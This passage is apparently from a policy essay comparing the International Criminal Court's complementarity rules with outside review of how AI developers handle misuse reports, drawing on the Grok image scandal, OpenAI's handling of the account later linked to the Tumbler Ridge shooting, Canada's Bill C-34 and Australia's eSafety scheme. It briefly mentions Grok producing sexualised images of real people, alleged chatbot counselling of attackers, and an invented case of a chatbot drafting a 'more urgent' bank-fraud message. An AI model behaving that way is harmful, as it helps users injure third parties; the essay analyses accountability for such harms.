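Ofcom had got some results more quickly by asking. It credits its contacts with xAI for restrictions the company introduced early in the year to stop the standalone service making images of real people in revealing clothes, a problem Ofcom had no power to investigate. Reuters' results from late January suggest that these restrictions either came later or did not work well at first. xAI has since also blocked pornographic image generation for UK users.

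A separate Ofcom exercise shows why the quality of X's decisions matters as well as their speed. In May, X promised to review British users' reports of terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average. Its first quarterly figures met that target, but Ofcom still has concerns about how effectively X removes illegal material.

### The European Commission and other authorities

On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. On 26 January, it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation covers whether X did this properly before and after it added Grok to the platform in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

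On the published record, X seems to have a weak case. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. But the investigation was still open on 3 December 2026. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce the Digital Services Act. AI Forensics points out, however, that the Act did not cover Grok's own website and app.

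Some authorities moved faster. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, two days before X announced its second set of curbs, and California's attorney general opened an investigation on the 14th. Because so many governments acted within a fortnight, and the press covered the story daily, nobody can say which of them persuaded X. Individual complaints probably didn't, since people had been filing them for weeks.

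### The account OpenAI banned

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge. Staff debated whether to tell the police. At the time, OpenAI contacted them only when it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and it concluded that the account did not meet that threshold. It banned the account and told no one outside the company.

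On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed eight people, including five students at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide there. OpenAI came forward afterwards. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports that the company also admitted Van Rootselaar had got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has said it found this account only after police named the shooter.

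OpenAI has acknowledged these basic facts, but much of the rest is allegation. Cia Edmonds, who is suing the company and whose 12-year-old daughter Maya Gebala survived gunshot wounds to the head and neck, says 12 employees argued for contacting the Canadian authorities. The public has not seen the chats, and British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to show them to the province.

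In late February OpenAI wrote to Canadian ministers that it had loosened its criteria for telling the police about a user, and would now consider doing so even if the user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. It said it would have reported the account it banned in June under the new criteria. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not notifying the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient".

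The letter concedes that the old threshold was wrong, but not that staff misapplied it, and perhaps they didn't. "Imminent" is a sensible test for deciding whether police need to respond immediately. It is less suitable for a teenager who may become dangerous over the following months, and in this case the killings came eight months after the ban. A reviewer who asked only whether OpenAI had followed its own policy might have approved the decision, much as a reviewer bound by X's rules might have approved the answer to Nisha.

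It is harder to say whether the decision was unreasonable given what OpenAI knew in June. Plenty of people write about violence to a chatbot because they are angry, ill or working on a novel. A fair judgement of the threshold would depend on how many other accounts OpenAI banned for similar conversations that summer, and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. The case for calling the police about every such account is strong if there were ten of them, but much weaker if there were ten thousand. OpenAI has not published the number of accounts, though Canada's Bill C-34 might eventually make part of it public.

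### The lawsuits

Edmonds filed the first suit in Vancouver in March for herself and her two daughters, naming five OpenAI entities, according to Western Standard's *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting survivor files civil suit against OpenAI*. She dropped it in April to join other families in suing in California. Their lawyers said the families sued there because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and because relatives of a wrongfully killed child often cannot recover anything in British Columbia. One of the lawyers is Jay Edelson, whose firm also represents Jane Doe.

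At the beginning of September, lawyers announced 30 more lawsuits by people who had witnessed the attack. Eby blamed OpenAI, saying the company had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

On 21 September the province and the Tumbler Ridge school district sued OpenAI in the federal court in San Francisco. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists the claims as negligence, "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", and liability for a defective product. Altman is also personally a defendant. The plaintiffs want a jury trial, compensation that would include the cost of a new secondary school, and an order meant to prevent anything similar.

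These claims go well beyond what OpenAI has admitted. The complaint alleges that a single call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the shooting. That depends on what the police would have done with the information in June 2025 and whether it would still have mattered in February. The claim of aiding and abetting depends on what ChatGPT wrote to Van Rootselaar. Sharma argued at a news conference that chatbots had counselled attackers in similar cases, but that is not evidence about this one. When the families moved their cases to California in April, no court had tested any of their claims.

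The suits may matter most for the evidence they disclose. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in April that the country's AI Safety Institute was working with OpenAI to assess its safety protocols. That could improve the rules for future cases, but it differs from examining the file on this account. The province asked for the chats and, according to Sharma, did not get them. A court can order OpenAI to hand them over, as Judge Kahn did in Doe's case, but the question reached a judge here only after a mass killing.

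### Who could have complained

If an outside body had existed in 2025 and had opened a file whenever someone complained about a developer's response, it would have had plenty of complaints about Grok by the first week of January 2026. The victims could see the images and the answers they got from X. The body could have checked the facts without the company's help by looking at Grok's public posts or repeating the Reuters test.

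A review body that relied on complaints would have received nothing about Tumbler Ridge. The people in danger did not know that the account existed. The user knew about the ban and might have appealed, but only to ask OpenAI to be more lenient. If any of the staff who had read the chats thought the decision was wrong, they would have needed permission to take a customer's private conversations outside the company, and somewhere to take them. Otherwise the case could have reached an outsider only if OpenAI had been obliged to refer it, or if an auditor had happened to pick it in a sample of banned accounts. Some people have since proposed an independent triage body for borderline cases, which would mean showing more private chats to more people.

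The two cases also required reviewers to act at different speeds. Nisha's image was online for about two days, and new versions were arriving while she waited. A regulator that takes 11 months can make X treat the next person better, but it could not have helped her. In the Tumbler Ridge case, eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. Even a fairly slow reviewer might have had time to read the chats, question the threshold and press OpenAI to call the police, if anyone had told it about the account.

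## Complementarity: how the International Criminal Court decides when to step in

An outside reviewer told about the Tumbler Ridge account would have needed a rule for deciding whether OpenAI had already dealt with it properly. Governments faced a similar problem in 1998, when they negotiated the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. National courts can often try the same people for the same acts, so the treaty needed a rule about who goes first.

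The international tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda had priority over national courts. The Rome Statute reversed that order through the principle of complementarity. States gave several reasons for the change, most prominently their sovereignty, according to *Complementarity in International Criminal Law* (2022), by a committee of lawyers at the International Law Association. The committee notes that the statute does not oblige states to investigate. It mostly encourages national trials by keeping the Court out while they are happening.

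### The order of questions in Article 17

Article 17 lists the circumstances in which the Court must turn a case away. The judges first check whether a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting the case, or has investigated it and decided not to prosecute. If neither is true, they do not consider the reasons for the inaction.

Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader charged over an attack on the village of Bogoro, challenged this order of questions in 2009. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had closed its own proceedings against him in October 2007 so that the Court could try him. Katanga argued that the Court had to refuse the case because Congolese courts were able to try him. The appeal judges rejected this argument in the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the Appeal of Mr. Germain Katanga against the Oral Decision* (2009). They held that a state's willingness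 and ability matter only when there are proceedings to assess, and that asking about them first would "put the cart before the horse". On Katanga's reading, a state that was willing and able in theory could have kept the Court out forever, even if it did nothing.

Katanga also warned that states would use up the Court's resources by handing over cases they could easily have prosecuted themselves. The judges replied that they had no power to order a state to investigate, so turning a case away might leave nobody dealing with it. They added that the Court may still decline a case that a state gives up.

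If a state has acted, the judges ask whether it did so genuinely. A state is unwilling if it uses the proceedings to shield the suspect. Unjustified delay, or proceedings that lack independence or impartiality, also count as unwillingness, but only if the state's conduct is inconsistent with an intent to bring the person to justice. A state is unable if its justice system has wholly or largely collapsed, or is unavailable, and as a result it cannot obtain the accused or the evidence, or otherwise carry out proceedings.

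Article 17 also bars the Court from trying someone whom a national court has already tried for the same conduct, unless that trial was a sham. The Court must also reject any case that is not grave enough to justify further action, even if no state has acted on it. The article does not define "sufficient gravity".

### What counts as a genuine investigation

According to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Policy on Complementarity and Cooperation* (2024), once the judges have issued an arrest warrant or a summons, a national case can block the ICC's only if it covers the same person and substantially the same conduct. The legal label matters less, so a state can prosecute mass killings as ordinary murders.

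The state also has to prove that it is investigating. Judges look for "tangible, concrete and progressive investigative steps", such as interviewing witnesses or carrying out forensic tests. Internal orders and progress reports can serve as proof, but a government's stated readiness to investigate is not enough. In two Kenyan cases, the judges refused to give up the cases on the basis of general judicial reforms or possible future inquiries.

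The Prosecutor defers more to states on the quality of an investigation. The Prosecutor considers whether the facts show an intent to shield someone, judged against the country's own laws and usual practice. A state can keep a case that the Prosecutor would have decided differently, and even one it honestly got wrong, unless its decision is so unreasonable or deficient that it amounts to inaction or unwillingness.

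### Notice, deferral and challenge

The Prosecutor can act on information from outsiders. Victims need not have gone to a national court first, whereas some online-safety laws require people to complain to the company before they approach a regulator. If the Prosecutor finds no reasonable basis for an investigation, he or she must tell the people who sent the information, which is more than OpenAI promises its British users.

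Before investigating on their own initiative or at a member state's request, the Prosecutor must notify the states that would normally handle the crimes. The Prosecutor can keep the notice confidential and leave out details to protect people or evidence. A state then has one month to reply that it is investigating or has already done so. If the state asks, the Prosecutor must defer to it unless the judges authorise the Court's investigation. The Prosecutor can request regular progress reports and reconsider the deferral after six months, or earlier if the state's willingness or ability to investigate has changed significantly.

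Later, a state or an accused person can challenge the Court's right to hear a particular case, normally once and no later than the start of the trial. When a state does this, the Prosecutor has to suspend the investigation until the judges rule. During a deferral or a challenge, the judges can still let prosecutors collect important evidence that might otherwise disappear.

### Positive complementarity and the two tracks

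Soon after the Court opened, its officials began to speak of "positive complementarity", the practice of helping and pressing national authorities to do their job, rather than waiting for them to fail, so that the Court need not act. The term does not appear in the Rome Statute, and its meaning has shifted. At a conference in Kampala in 2010, member states insisted that the Court was not a development agency and that they should help one another instead. The International Law Association's committee found that member states and the Prosecutor's office were still using the term differently in 2021.

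The 2024 policy describes two tracks, partnership and vigilance. Under partnership, the Prosecutor's office shares evidence and expertise with national investigators and signs cooperation agreements with governments. Under vigilance, it continues its own investigations and prosecutions where states do not act. The policy summarizes this approach as "If States step up, the Office will step out." Both tracks can run at once, as in November 2021, when the Prosecutor opened an investigation in Venezuela and signed a cooperation agreement with its government.

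Colombia is the longest-running example. In June 2004 the Prosecutor's office opened a preliminary examination of crimes by government forces, paramilitaries and rebels. At this stage, the office decides whether to investigate. According to the International Criminal Court's summary of the case, at the time of an interim report in 2012 Colombia was running many relevant cases but neglecting certain kinds of suspect and crime. Over the following years, Colombian authorities widened their investigations, including to the people who appeared most responsible.

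In June 2021 the office began consulting on benchmarks for deciding whether to close the examination or open an investigation. Karim Khan, who became Prosecutor that month, did not continue with the plan (Human Rights Watch, 2021). On 28 October, Khan closed the 17-year examination and signed an agreement with Colombia's president, Iván Duque. ICTJ's *ICC Closes Preliminary War Crimes Examination into Colombia After 17 Years* (2021) quotes Khan saying that Colombia had "stepped up". The agreement was the first of its kind with a member state, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action, and lets the Prosecutor reconsider if Colombia falls short. Human Rights Watch's Americas director, José Miguel Vivanco, called the closure "premature, misinformed, and detrimental to justice" in a tweet quoted in ABS-CBN's *ICC closes preliminary war crimes examination into Colombia after 17 years*. The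 office published its full reasons only in November 2023.

The Court credits its own engagement for some of Colombia's progress, which is plausible. But Colombia had other reasons to act, since it was also negotiating an end to a long civil war and created a special court for that purpose.

### Does the threat of a case move states?

In *Proactive Complementarity (Revisited)*, the law professor William Burke-White calls the threat of prosecution the Court's "single most powerful tool" for getting states to act. Most governments do not want foreign judges to take over, so they may prefer to prosecute suspects themselves. Burke-White cites early evidence of this from Bosnia, where the Yugoslavia tribunal was operating, and from the Congo. He argues that the Court's record of indictments and arrests now makes its threats believable.

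Burke-White also admits that the Court cannot prosecute all the cases already before it, with 17 situations under investigation and more than 50 people indicted. This weakens the threat somewhat, because a government that knows this may gamble that the Court will never get to its case.

In their commentary on the 2024 policy, staff of Human Rights Watch and the human rights federation FIDH reached a similar view of what moves governments. In the preliminary examinations that Human Rights Watch observed in Guinea, Colombia, Georgia and the United Kingdom, the Prosecutor's influence seemed to depend on how worried the authorities were about an investigation and on how the office dealt with them. The staff therefore object that the policy covers partnership at length but includes very little on how the office will exercise vigilance. Between 2011 and 2020 the office published yearly reports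 on its examinations, which it sometimes used to tell governments what they had to do to avoid an investigation. It then replaced them with less detailed reports. During the consultation, 42 civil society groups asked for regular, detailed reports on each country, and got only part of what they wanted.

Governments can also learn to look as if they are investigating. Amnesty International's *Submission to ICC-OTP Consultation on Complementarity and Cooperation Policy*, which comments on an earlier draft of the policy, calls Britain's response to allegations against its troops in Iraq a "roadmap for obstructionism". The Prosecutor's office found that British forces had committed war crimes, but closed its examination in December 2020 after six years in which Britain's inquiries had produced no prosecutions. In Nigeria, the authorities prosecuted captured members of the armed group Boko Haram,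 mostly low-ranking fighters, while the army examined and dismissed allegations against its own soldiers. The Prosecutor concluded in 2020 that none of this covered the relevant cases. Amnesty complains that the office had not opened an investigation by 2023, 13 years into the process. It wants the Prosecutor to set public benchmarks with deadlines, and to act when a state misses them.

The International Law Association's committee lists 22 barriers to national prosecutions, from corruption and a lack of evidence to time limits on bringing charges. The threat of ICC intervention may persuade a government that sees trials as against its interests, but it does much less for one whose courts cannot protect witnesses. The committee also found that little was known about what the Prosecutor's office had done in its first decade to put positive complementarity into practice. It warned that an office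 too closely involved in building up a country's courts may struggle to judge them impartially.

Burke-White's claim is most convincing for governments that are able to prosecute and fear embarrassment if the Court overrules them. Nobody knows how often the threat works, because nobody can observe what Colombia would have done without the Court's scrutiny.

### Article 17 applied to a developer

These writers were all concerned with states. The comparison with AI developers is drawn here, and is an analogy rather than a legal argument.

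| Test | At the Court | At a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | No state is investigating the same person for the same conduct | Nobody has looked into the reported user and conduct |
| Unwillingness | The state shields the suspect, stalls or runs a biased process | The company runs a sham inquiry, or one designed to protect itself |
| Inability | The justice system has collapsed or cannot obtain the suspect or evidence | The company lacks trained staff, or has no control over a model it has released |
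| Gravity | The case is serious enough for an international court | The harm is serious enough for an outside reviewer |

Inaction is probably the most useful of these tests, because the reviewer does not have to prove bad faith. An unanswered report suggests inaction but does not prove it, so the reviewer would ask for a record showing that someone had opened the account and read the relevant chats. xAI's automated reply to a jailbreak report would not count as action, and neither would the careful review that OpenAI promised Jane Doe, unless OpenAI could show that the review took place.

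The requirement that both person and conduct match would matter in Doe's case too. OpenAI's August review of the man's account was about weapons, and Doe's November email was about stalking. Because the conduct differed, OpenAI could not have pointed to the August review as its answer to her.

The inability test fits AI developers less well than it fits states. A state whose courts have collapsed in a war may have had little choice, but a rich company with only three people reading misuse reports has chosen not to hire more. If the shortage continues after a warning, the reviewer might reasonably treat it as unwillingness. A developer may be truly unable to stop someone from misusing a model they have downloaded, but a reviewer would be no better placed to do so.

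The biggest gap in the Court's approach is its handling of honest mistakes. Complementarity was designed to catch states that do nothing or pretend to act, and it does little to correct a company that applies a bad threshold in good faith. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a reviewer following this approach would ask whether OpenAI's staff were protecting the company or had made an indefensible decision. If neither was true, the reviewer would let the decision stand, even if they disagreed with it.

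Positive complementarity may transfer better. Ofcom in effect used both tracks when it talked to xAI about limiting Grok's standalone service while formally investigating X. That is only one example, but a reviewer would deal repeatedly with the same few large developers, so a few well-chosen cases might influence how those developers handle the rest.

### An invented report, step by step

Suppose a woman writes to a developer on 1 March about a man who took $40,000 from her father by pretending to work in the fraud department of her father's bank. She includes the man's email address and several of his messages, one of which still begins with a chatbot's offer of "a more urgent version". By 15 March she has received only an automated reply, so she complains to an outside body that follows the Court's rules.

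The body checks whether anyone at the company has examined this man's account for this fraud and finds no sign that anyone has. The case is therefore admissible if it is grave enough. The Court's experience with massacres doesn't help the body decide whether the loss of one family's savings is grave enough. The body would need its own threshold, and in this case it decides to go ahead.

It notifies the company the same day, leaving out the woman's name because she is afraid of the man. On 14 April, just inside the one-month limit, the company replies that its fraud team is investigating and asks the body to defer. Under the Court's rules, the body must defer unless a panel of judges authorises it to continue. While it defers, it can ask the company for progress reports.

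What happens next depends on what the company sends:

- **A description of its new filter against bank impersonation.** The filter may protect other people, but it is not an inquiry into this man. Like the Kenyan judicial reforms, it leaves the case admissible.
- **A record showing that an investigator read his chats and decided he was writing training material for bank staff.** The body may find this naive. To call the company unwilling, it would need more, such as a message telling the investigator to close the file because the lawyers were worried, or chats that no reasonable person could read that way.
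- **An admission that the chats are in Romanian and nobody on the team reads it.** The company is unable to investigate, though it could fix this by hiring a translator.
- **Proof that the man ran a downloaded copy of the model on his own computer.** The company has no account to examine and no chats to read, so the body can only suggest that the woman go to the police.

If the company sends nothing useful and the body waits for the scheduled review of its deferral, it will look at the case again in mid-October, by which time the man will have had more than seven months to call other people's parents.

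### Where the comparison breaks down

The Court defers to states mainly because they are sovereign. Because companies are not sovereign, a legislature can require a developer to answer questions, hand over records or reopen a case, whereas the judges in Katanga's appeal could not order a state to investigate. An oversight body would resemble the Court in this respect only if it were voluntary, since companies would then have to be persuaded to join, much as states had to be persuaded to ratify the treaty.

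There are still practical reasons to let the developer go first. Douglass Cassel, a law professor who contributed to the same online debate as Burke-White, prefers national trials when all else is equal, because national courts can handle more cases and are closer to victims and witnesses. Similarly, a developer has the logs and can suspend an account within minutes. If it handles the report well, fewer strangers also read the customer's private chats. But these reasons no longer apply if the company fails to use its advantages, for example by leaving a death threat unread for a week.

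A developer that investigates a misuse report may have to examine its own safeguards and staff as well as the customer. This makes it more like a state investigating its own soldiers than one prosecuting a rebel commander. Britain and Nigeria were investigating their own soldiers in the cases where, by Amnesty International's account, complementarity worked worst. A developer could easily repeat the Nigerian pattern by banning the user and closing the file without asking why the model helped him or why no one had read the report. A reviewer could guard against this by treating the user's conduct and the developer's as separate cases, and deferring much less to the developer on its own conduct.

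The Court can move more slowly partly because it deals mostly with crimes that have already happened, and can still punish them years later. A reviewer often needs to stop misuse that is still going on. Shorter deadlines would help, and in an emergency a month could be cut to a few hours. The reviewer could also use a power like the Court's to preserve evidence, and on the first day order the company to keep the account's logs, before anyone has decided who is right. The European Commission did something similar when it told X to keep its documents about Grok. The reviewer could start reading the file while the company finished its own inquiry.

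Both the Court and an outside reviewer of AI developers have trouble getting evidence. The Court relies on governments for documents, and in one Kenyan case the judges found "substantial unexplained delay" in the government's answers to requests for cooperation. The Prosecutor can also turn to other sources, such as witnesses and local human rights groups. A reviewer could do the same for Grok's public images, but the developer may be the only source for a private chat.

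The Court partly solves this by requiring the state to prove that it is investigating. A reviewer could likewise treat any report as unexamined unless the developer produced a record of its work. The reviewer could then step in if a developer ignored a report, and the person who sent it would not have to prove what happened inside the company. Unwillingness would still be hard to show, because the most revealing messages are those a company least wants to hand over. Developers would also learn what kind of record satisfied the reviewer. Amnesty describes governments setting up panels and inquiries to keep the Court from stepping in, and a company could similarly produce an orderly record of an investigation whose outcome it had already chosen.

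## Regulators that act when a company has not

Several countries have online safety regulators that can order companies to take down content or change how they work. Some of these regulators decide individual complaints, while others only check whether a company's own complaint system works. Some also have an exhaustion requirement, which means a person must seek a remedy from the company before going to the regulator. Legislators wrote most of the laws these regulators enforce with social networks in mind, so someone who reports a public post usually has more rights than someone who reports misuse of a chatbot.

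### The progress of Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission, with three to five full-time members, to enforce new duties on social media and chatbot companies. It has separate rules for each kind of service.

The bill is not yet law. It passed second reading in the House of Commons on 29 October, according to *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*, an article in the right-wing outlet Rebel News. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that by 5 December the heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority on the committee, so it can decide which amendments pass.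 The bill then needs a final vote in the House and must pass the Senate.

The Commission would also take time to set up. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) quotes the Conservative MP Jacob Mantle telling the House that the government expects this to take 12 to 18 months or more. Even if the bill passed in spring 2027, the Commission might not handle its first complaint until well into 2028. The cabinet also has to decide how many users a service must have before the duties apply to it.

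### When someone flags an image on social media

The fullest procedure in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) applies to two kinds of social media content: material that sexually victimises a child, and intimate images shared without consent. The second kind includes AI-made pictures that show an identifiable person as nude, nearly nude or engaged in explicit sexual activity and that people are likely to mistake for real recordings.

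Under section 44, once a user flags content, the company has 24 hours to either dismiss the flag or hide the content from everyone in Canada. The cabinet can change that period. The company can dismiss a flag only if the flag is trivial, frivolous, vexatious or made in bad faith, or if it repeats an earlier one and needs no further work. The company therefore has to hide a picture before deciding whether it is an intimate image.

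Section 45 covers that decision. The person who posted the picture and the person who flagged it can both put their case, and the company then decides as soon as feasible. Under section 46, either of them can ask the company to reconsider, which starts another round of arguments. Regulations will set the length of each round. If the company's first decision is that the picture is not an intimate image, it may put the picture back up, even while it reconsiders.

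Section 68 lets any person in Canada complain to the Commission, but only after they have used their "best efforts" to get a remedy from the company under sections 44 and 46. Under the bill, regulations would set out what the Commission should consider when it judges those efforts.

This seems to be a fairly soft exhaustion requirement, because a person has to try the company's procedure but does not necessarily have to finish it. That matters if a company wrongly dismisses a flag on the first day or ignores it. Section 46 allows reconsideration only of a decision made under section 45, and in either case there would be no such decision. A strict rule would leave the victim waiting for a decision that the company did not intend to make.

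The Commission can dismiss frivolous and repeated complaints. In all other cases it must immediately order the company to hide the content, before hearing from anyone. It then hears both sides and either lifts the order or makes it permanent. The Federal Court can enforce these orders, and a company that disobeys one can be fined up to 5% of its worldwide revenue or C$20 million, whichever is greater.

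The bill sets no deadline for the Commission's first look at a complaint, but the Commission must work as "informally and expeditiously" as fairness allows. If thousands of people complain at once, a backlog could still leave a picture online for weeks, even though the company had only a day to deal with it.

Suppose that Nisha, the woman in India whose picture Grok edited, had lived in Canada under Bill C-34. X told her that the image did not break its rules, but those rules would not settle the matter. The Commission would ask whether a realistic picture of her in a bikini showed her "nearly nude", a phrase that the bill does not define. If it did, X should have hidden the picture within 24 hours of her flag, but it stayed up for nearly twice that long.

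She would still have had trouble with the man himself. The duties do not cover private messages, so the law would not help if he sent her more versions that way. The Commission can request information about a complaint, but not personal information, so it could not use that power to find out who he was. X would have to ask his permission to pass on his contact details, and he could refuse.

Hiding reported pictures before reviewing them also has a drawback for people who post lawful ones. Somebody could flag an embarrassing but legal photograph and get it hidden until the company reached a decision. Josh Dehaas of the Canadian Constitution Foundation, a civil liberties group, told MPs that companies facing heavy penalties would remove lawful speech to be safe. According to Rebel News, he objects mainly to the bill's broader duty to reduce users' exposure to harmful content. His organisation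 supports measures against sharing intimate images without consent. For reports of such images, occasionally hiding a lawful picture for a few days is probably acceptable.

### When someone flags a chatbot

Section 44 of Canada's Bill C-34 would require only social media companies to assess users' reports of harmful content within 24 hours, and only for two of the bill's seven kinds of harmful content. Mondaq's *Bill C-34*, a bulletin from the law firm Torys, wrongly applies this requirement to chatbot companies as well, and to harmful content in general. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, a summary for the public, correctly lists the duty to remove content under social media alone. It also says that people can complain to the Commission only about content covered by that duty.

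Chatbot companies get a much lighter set of rules. Section 56 requires them to give users an easy way to flag three things:

- harmful content that the chatbot has communicated, such as encouragement of violence;
- the company's failure to deal with a user who has expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or seriously hurt someone;
- harmful behaviour by the chatbot, such as posing as a doctor or using manipulation to build an emotional attachment.

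The bill then requires the company only to confirm that it received the flag. A social media company must also tell the person what, if anything, it did about the content. OpenAI could therefore comply with section 56 by sending an automatic receipt to everyone who flagged ChatGPT.

Section 57 adds a contact person, who must listen to users' concerns and direct them to help, including the company's own complaints procedure or the Commission. Under section 58, the company must publish a digital safety plan, which would include how many flags it received, how it sorted and assessed them, and what it did about them. A social media company must also report how long it took to act on flags, but a chatbot company need not. A chatbot company could therefore report that it had acted on 90% of its flags without revealing that it usually took three months.

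These provisions would apply to ChatGPT only if it counts as a chatbot service. The definition has five parts, one of which is that people can use the system to simulate a lasting, human-like relationship. The law firm Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* argues that ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude meet the other four and calls this one the least certain. But the system only has to be capable of such use, and people already confide in general-purpose chatbots, so ChatGPT probably qualifies. If a developer only supplies the model behind another company's companion app, the duties seem to fall on the app's operator.

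Jane Doe's case shows a more basic problem. The three kinds of flag mostly concern what a chatbot does to the person using it, whereas Doe wanted to report what a user was doing to her. Fake psychological reports about an ex-girlfriend do not obviously fit any of the seven kinds of harmful content. She might have flagged OpenAI's failure to deal with a user who intended to hurt someone, but she had never seen his chats, so she could not have known what he had told ChatGPT. Section 56 also gives the flagging tool to "a user of the service", and a stalker's target may never have used ChatGPT.

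She could still write to the Commission without going to the company first. Section 65 lets any person in Canada make submissions about a chatbot's harmful content or behaviour, or about a company's steps to comply with the law. However, the Commission would not have to investigate her case, give her a decision or reply. It may pass her submission on to the company without naming her.

Doe's letter might still help, because the Commission's enforcement powers cover chatbots as well as social media. Its inspectors can demand documents. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that a company is breaking the law, it can order the company to comply, and it can impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If fifty people reported that OpenAI never acknowledged their flags, the Commission would have an obvious case. It would have a weaker case if OpenAI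 had sent Doe her receipt and then done nothing, because the bill contains no clear duty to investigate a warning about a particular user.

Treating chatbots differently is partly justified. A picture on X does harm for as long as strangers can see it, so hiding it is a useful remedy. A chatbot's answer has usually reached its only reader by the time anyone complains, which is a reason not to copy the removal procedure. But this difference is no reason to excuse the company from reporting the outcome of a flag or publishing its response times. It also does not justify the lack of any way to ask the Commission to look at a dangerous user's account.

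The Commission could fix some of this without going back to Parliament. The bill allows it to make regulations about chatbot flagging tools and about what companies must do when a user expresses an intention to seriously hurt someone. Under these regulations, it might require a person to read urgent flags within a day. Giving people like Doe a right to a decision from the Commission would probably take an amendment. McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's Bill C-34* points out that the bill also does not create a general right to sue platforms for online harms.

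### Telling the police about a user

Marc Miller, the minister responsible for Bill C-34, cited Tumbler Ridge before the heritage committee as an example of what online hate can lead to. Yet the bill would not oblige a company to tell the police about a dangerous user. Section 17 would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

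That wording does not require the danger to be imminent, whereas the test OpenAI applied to Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 did. The guidelines could therefore have favoured calling the police, though OpenAI could still have decided against it because they would not be binding. The minister would have to start a review within three years of the relevant section taking effect, and the review must recommend whether to make notification compulsory.

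A policy brief by two Canadian researchers, Owen and Hayes, may help explain the government's caution. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, they cited Tumbler Ridge and Grok as reasons to bring chatbots under online safety law, since no Canadian regulator could examine the companies' decisions. But they warned that a law that put reporting first would raise privacy and constitutional problems and distract from the design of the products.

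Chatbot companies would have to state in their safety plans any criteria they use for notifying the police, how many notifications they made, and which agencies they contacted. The Commission would also see the circumstances of the notifications, but the public version of the plan would have to omit these and any other details that could harm a criminal investigation.

The bill does not specifically require companies to disclose how many users they considered reporting to the police but decided not to. Outsiders would also need that number to judge OpenAI's threshold for reporting. Section 58 covers flags from users, but OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account. The Commission could require the number by regulation, and the bill's purpose gives it good reason to.

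Employees may be more useful than statistics in a case like this. Under section 66, someone who works for a chatbot company can make a submission to the Commission and ask it to keep their identity confidential. An OpenAI employee who disagreed with the decision not to call the police could at least have taken the concern to the Commission. However, the bill does not itself prohibit retaliation, and it does not say whether the employee could hand over a customer's private chats.

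### Australia's two kinds of complaint

Australia's eSafety Commissioner is a regulator that can already investigate individual cases of cyberbullying of children, serious online abuse of adults, image-based abuse, and illegal or restricted content. Whether a victim has to approach the company first depends on the type of case.

For cyberbullying and adult cyber abuse, eSafety requires people to first report the material to the service used to send, post or share it. If the service does not remove it within 48 hours, they can report it to eSafety, according to South Australia Police's *Dealing with online abuse*, which predates a change in the law. People can report image-based abuse and illegal content to eSafety immediately.

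An Australian can thus take a complaint about an intimate image straight to the regulator, while a Canadian would have to try the company first. The company would have to hide the picture within a day unless it found grounds to dismiss the flag, which makes Canada's rule less harsh. But the victim would still be relying on the company to act correctly when they most need help. Australia's rule is easier on the victim but probably more expensive for the regulator, which has to handle cases that a company might have settled in an hour.

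Where Australia does require people to go to the company first, it sets a waiting period. A teenager who is still being bullied two days after reporting the posts only has to show when they reported them, not that they tried hard enough or that the company acted in bad faith.

Australia's Parliament passed an amendment on 25 November 2026 that shortens the time a company has to answer a complaint. The limit will fall from two days to one, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*. Under the September draft, the shorter removal times would start the day after royal assent, according to Mondaq's *Digital Duty Of Care* (2026).

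According to eSafety's *Frequently asked questions*, eSafety can order a service to remove material within 24 hours of receiving a notice once it decides that a complaint meets the legal threshold. A victim of adult cyber abuse could get a post taken down in about two days, plus the time eSafety needs to assess the complaint. People who report cyberbullying or adult cyber abuse have to identify themselves, but those who report image-based abuse can use an email account that does not reveal their name.

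eSafety's *Need help dealing with violent or distressing online content?* sets out a high threshold for adults. The material must be severely abusive, as well as menacing, harassing or offensive, and the sender must be likely to have intended to harm the target. Only the target, or someone with their authority, can report it. If the complaint succeeds, the regulator can act against the abuser as well as the service, and can penalise a person who refuses to remove the material. It therefore does not have to rely entirely on the company, whereas most outside reviewers of AI misuse would.

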